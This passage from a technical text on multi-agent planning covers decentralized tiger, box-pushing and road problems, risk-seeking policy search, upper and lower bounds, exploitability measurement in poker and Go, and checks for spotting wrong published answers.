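| Roads, 5 × 5 grid, 14 uncertain | 10 million | out of memory or time | 531.13 (4,116) | 873.16 (1,707) |
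| Collecting, 5 × 5 grid, 4 boxes | 2.8 million | out of memory or time | 237.09 (8,510) | 315.56 (4,662) |

Multi-agent A∗ ran out of memory on the smallest road problem with a horizon of only ten steps.

IDPP can't handle a noisy sensor like the one in the tiger problem. It is also guaranteed to reach only an equilibrium, which can be worse than the optimum. On the smallest problem, Inf-JESP found a better answer. Even the equilibrium guarantee depends on accurate best responses. The published pseudocode replaces each policy with a new one without checking that the new one is better, so an inexact response could lower the value.

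### Looking for a better place to stop

Sinha and colleagues try to steer the search away from poor equilibria. In their policies, each player chooses an action and a new memory state using only the latest observation and the current memory state. Their algorithm improves one player's rule at one time step, and initially it replaces the average reward with a risk-seeking measure:

(1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × reward))

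A large λ gives a lot of weight to a small chance of a high reward. Suppose the follower in the box-pushing table pushes left with probability 0.2. The leader earns 2 on average by pushing left and 4 by pushing right, so under ordinary JESP she pushes right and the search ends at 5. With λ = 1, pushing left scores 8.39 and pushing right scores 4.78, so she chooses left and the search reaches 10.

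This wouldn't work if the follower never pushed left. The algorithm therefore mixes each new rule with the old one, which keeps alternatives available for longer. It gradually lowers λ to zero, so the final rounds maximise the ordinary average.

On the 100-step box-pushing problem, the algorithm reached a value of 2,352 with two memory states per player, but less than 780 when either of the two devices was missing. Four memory states raised the value to 2,421, above the 2,366 that sequential backups achieved. On the 100-step tiger problem, the value was −123 with one memory state, 120 with two and 152 with four, well below the 170.91 that players can earn by repeating short plans. Each figure is the best of five starts, with settings tuned separately for each problem.

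Each sweep takes polynomial time in the size of the model and the number of memory states. For a fixed λ, the risk-seeking value never falls and the search converges. The paper defines a local optimum as a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing their whole policy, but the convergence theorem covers only a change at a single time step, which is a weaker guarantee when memory is limited. Suppose a player sees which side a coin landed on and must name that side one step later, when the coin is out of sight. If he remembers nothing and always says "heads", changing only what he stores has no effect, and changing only what he says can't help because he has stored nothing. He is right half the time, but would always be right if he changed both rules.

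### Checking an answer when the reward is shared

The planner first checks the value of the policies, since a search may report an inaccurate estimate. For two controllers, the planner can adapt the earlier equation for a pair of policy trees by adding a discount factor and replacing each player's history with their current memory node. This gives one linear equation for each combination of state and nodes, so evaluating a pair of controllers is easy compared with finding a good pair. In the tiger problem with six nodes each, there are 72 equations. When there are too many equations to solve, the planner can simulate the policies and report the sampling error. With 10,000 runs and a standard deviation of 100, the standard error is 1.

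The exact value of any pair of policies is a lower bound on the optimum. An easier problem, such as one in which the players share their observations, can provide an upper bound, and the gap between the two bounds is the most that another pair could gain. In the road problem, the two robots earn 500 each for reaching their goals and lose reward for travelling, so no pair of policies can earn more than 1,000. IDPP's value of 873 on the largest grid is therefore at least 87 percent of the optimum.

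A wide gap between an answer's value and the upper bound doesn't show that the answer is bad. In the two-step tiger problem, letting the players share observations gives an upper bound of 10.815, but the optimum is −4. Since even approximation is NEXP-hard in general, a planner can't always expect to close such a gap.

Restarting the search from different policies can find a better equilibrium. Yang You and colleagues ran Inf-JESP from 500 random starts on the infinite-horizon tiger problem with γ = 0.9. The final values averaged −35.47, which is worse than the −20 from always listening and never opening a door. But the best of 100 starts averaged 13.44 over five trials, almost the same as the 13.448 from a near-optimal method.

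If each start has a 5 percent chance of leading to the optimum, 100 starts all miss it only 0.6 percent of the time. But the planner usually doesn't know that chance, and if it is one in a million, 100 identical results are weak evidence that the answer is optimal. Restarts also need different starting policies. Inf-JESP can start from the solution to the problem with shared observations, but repeating that start gives the same answer. That start worked well on the tiger problem, reaching 13.44 in about 200 seconds. On the can-collecting problem, it reached at most 26.57, while random starts averaged 30.60 and the near-optimal value was 31.93.

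### Measuring exploitability

When the players have opposite rewards, the planner can test the leader's policy by computing the follower's best response to it. The policy's shortfall is V⋆ − B₁(π₁), the optimal value minus what the leader earns against that response. V⋆ may be unknown, but the leader can't guarantee herself more than she would earn by best responding to a candidate follower policy, so that amount is an upper bound on V⋆.

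In a single round of the heads-or-tails game in state 0, if the leader plays heads 80 percent of the time, a best-responding follower wins 0.6 on average, so her policy guarantees −0.6. If the follower plays heads 25 percent of the time, her best response wins 0.5. The optimal value must therefore lie between −0.6 and 0.5, and it is 0. The width of this interval, 1.1, is called NashConv. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, here 0.55. It is zero exactly when the two policies form an equilibrium. For a planner who needs only the leader's policy, her own shortfall of 0.6 matters more than this average.

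In a large game, the planner may have to search for a good reply instead of computing the best one. Apart from sampling error, this can't overstate exploitability, which is measured by the maximum that any reply can win. If a trained opponent wins 0.1 per game against the leader, a better opponent might win much more.

Timbers and colleagues measured this error in games where the true answer is known. They used a neural network and tree search, much like AlphaZero, to train an opponent against a fixed policy. In Leduc poker, which has a very small deck, this opponent achieved 86 percent of the true NashConv for a random policy and 93 percent for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They also compared it with local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and relies on a poker rule of thumb. The next table shows results for simple policies in a larger poker game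 with restricted bet sizes, in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game.

| Policy tested | True value | Trained opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the true value of a policy that the other measured almost perfectly. A planner should therefore run several methods and keep the highest result, which is still a lower bound on the true value.

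Ordinary matches can be even less informative. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium policy beat the trained policy by only 0.72 per game, although the trained policy's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than that of random play. An equilibrium policy is designed to limit its own losses rather than exploit the other player's mistakes.

In chess, the trained opponent learned to beat a version of AlphaZero from early in its training but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it never won against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. Its failure therefore isn't good evidence that those versions were hard to exploit. In Go, the opponent found a highly effective way to beat a strong version by exploiting the end of the game, although this took longer when that version searched more. AlphaZero passed when it predicted a win with high confidence, but it lost because the computer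 rules counted stones that human players would have removed as dead.

These experiments ran for a day, using 64 of Google's TPU chips to play and four to learn. In Leduc poker, the trained opponent took 150 seconds, while an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, so the exact calculation is the better test whenever the game is small enough.

### Checking a commitment when rewards differ

Alternating best responses is the wrong method when the players' rewards differ, because it loses the benefit of commitment. In the matrix game used earlier to compare definitions, suppose the leader starts with D. The follower answers with R, which gives the leader 2. Her best response to R is U, which gives her 3, but the follower then switches to L and she gets 1. The search stops there, although she could get almost 2.5 by committing to a mixture.

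The planner should take the leader's final policy, recompute the follower's best response from scratch, and compute her value against it. If the recomputed response is inexact, this estimate could be too high or too low, because the follower's mistakes may help or hurt her. His mistakes can only lower the estimate when the two players share a reward, and can only raise it when their rewards are opposite.

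Next, the planner should look for near-ties. In the door example, opening the door with probability 0.35 is worth 2.53 to the leader. Raising the probability to 0.36 changes the leader's value only to 2.55, but lowering it to 0.34 makes the follower wait, and the leader's value drops to −6.8.

A more systematic test adds a tolerance δ to the two-pass method for ties and finds the leader's worst outcome when the follower may choose any action within δ of his best. Over the whole game, such choices lower his value by at most δ/(1 − γ). At 0.35, waiting for one step lowers his value by 0.017, so a tolerance of 0.02 permits it and her worst-case value falls to −7. At 0.5, waiting lowers his value by 0.35, and her policy passes the same test. In this case its value is also higher, at 2.73.

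### Signs of a wrong answer

| Sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The value is above a valid upper bound | An error in the model or the evaluation, or a policy that uses information the player doesn't have |
| With a shared reward, the value falls between rounds | An inexact response that the program accepted without a check, or sampling noise |
| Different starts end at different values | Several stopping points, of which even the best may be poor |
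| More memory gives a lower value | A search that got stuck, since players can ignore extra memory |
| Several short plans in a row beat the long plan | A long plan that isn't optimal |
| Estimated exploitability is negative | A reply that is worse than the policy the player already had |
| A trained opponent never wins | A strong policy, or an opponent with nothing to learn from |
| A small change in the leader's policy moves her value a lot | A near-tie for the follower |

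Some of these signs appear in published results. On the 50-step tiger problem, the algorithm of Sinha and colleagues reached 71.64 with three memory states but only 69.71 with four. Players with four memory states could have ignored one and matched 71.64, so the four-state search must have missed a better policy.

The best published values for the 20-step tiger problem also fail the test with short plans. Sequential backups reached 30.37, and Sinha and colleagues reached 31.58 with three memory states. The same paper by Sinha and colleagues lists a value of 12.22 for an eight-step plan from the occupancy-state search. Players who follow the best three-step plan four times and then this eight-step plan earn 4 × 5.191 + 12.22 = 32.98, more than either published value. For 50 steps, repeating the three-step plan fourteen times and then following the eight-step plan earns 84.89, while the best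 value in the same comparison is 81.03.

In the original JESP experiments, Nair and colleagues reported −6 as the optimum for the three-step tiger problem, and both JESP and a search through all policy pairs gave that figure. The agents get −6 if they both always listen, but under the published rewards, switching one agent to a best response raises the value to −0.28. Neither program can therefore have correctly solved the problem in the paper's tables.
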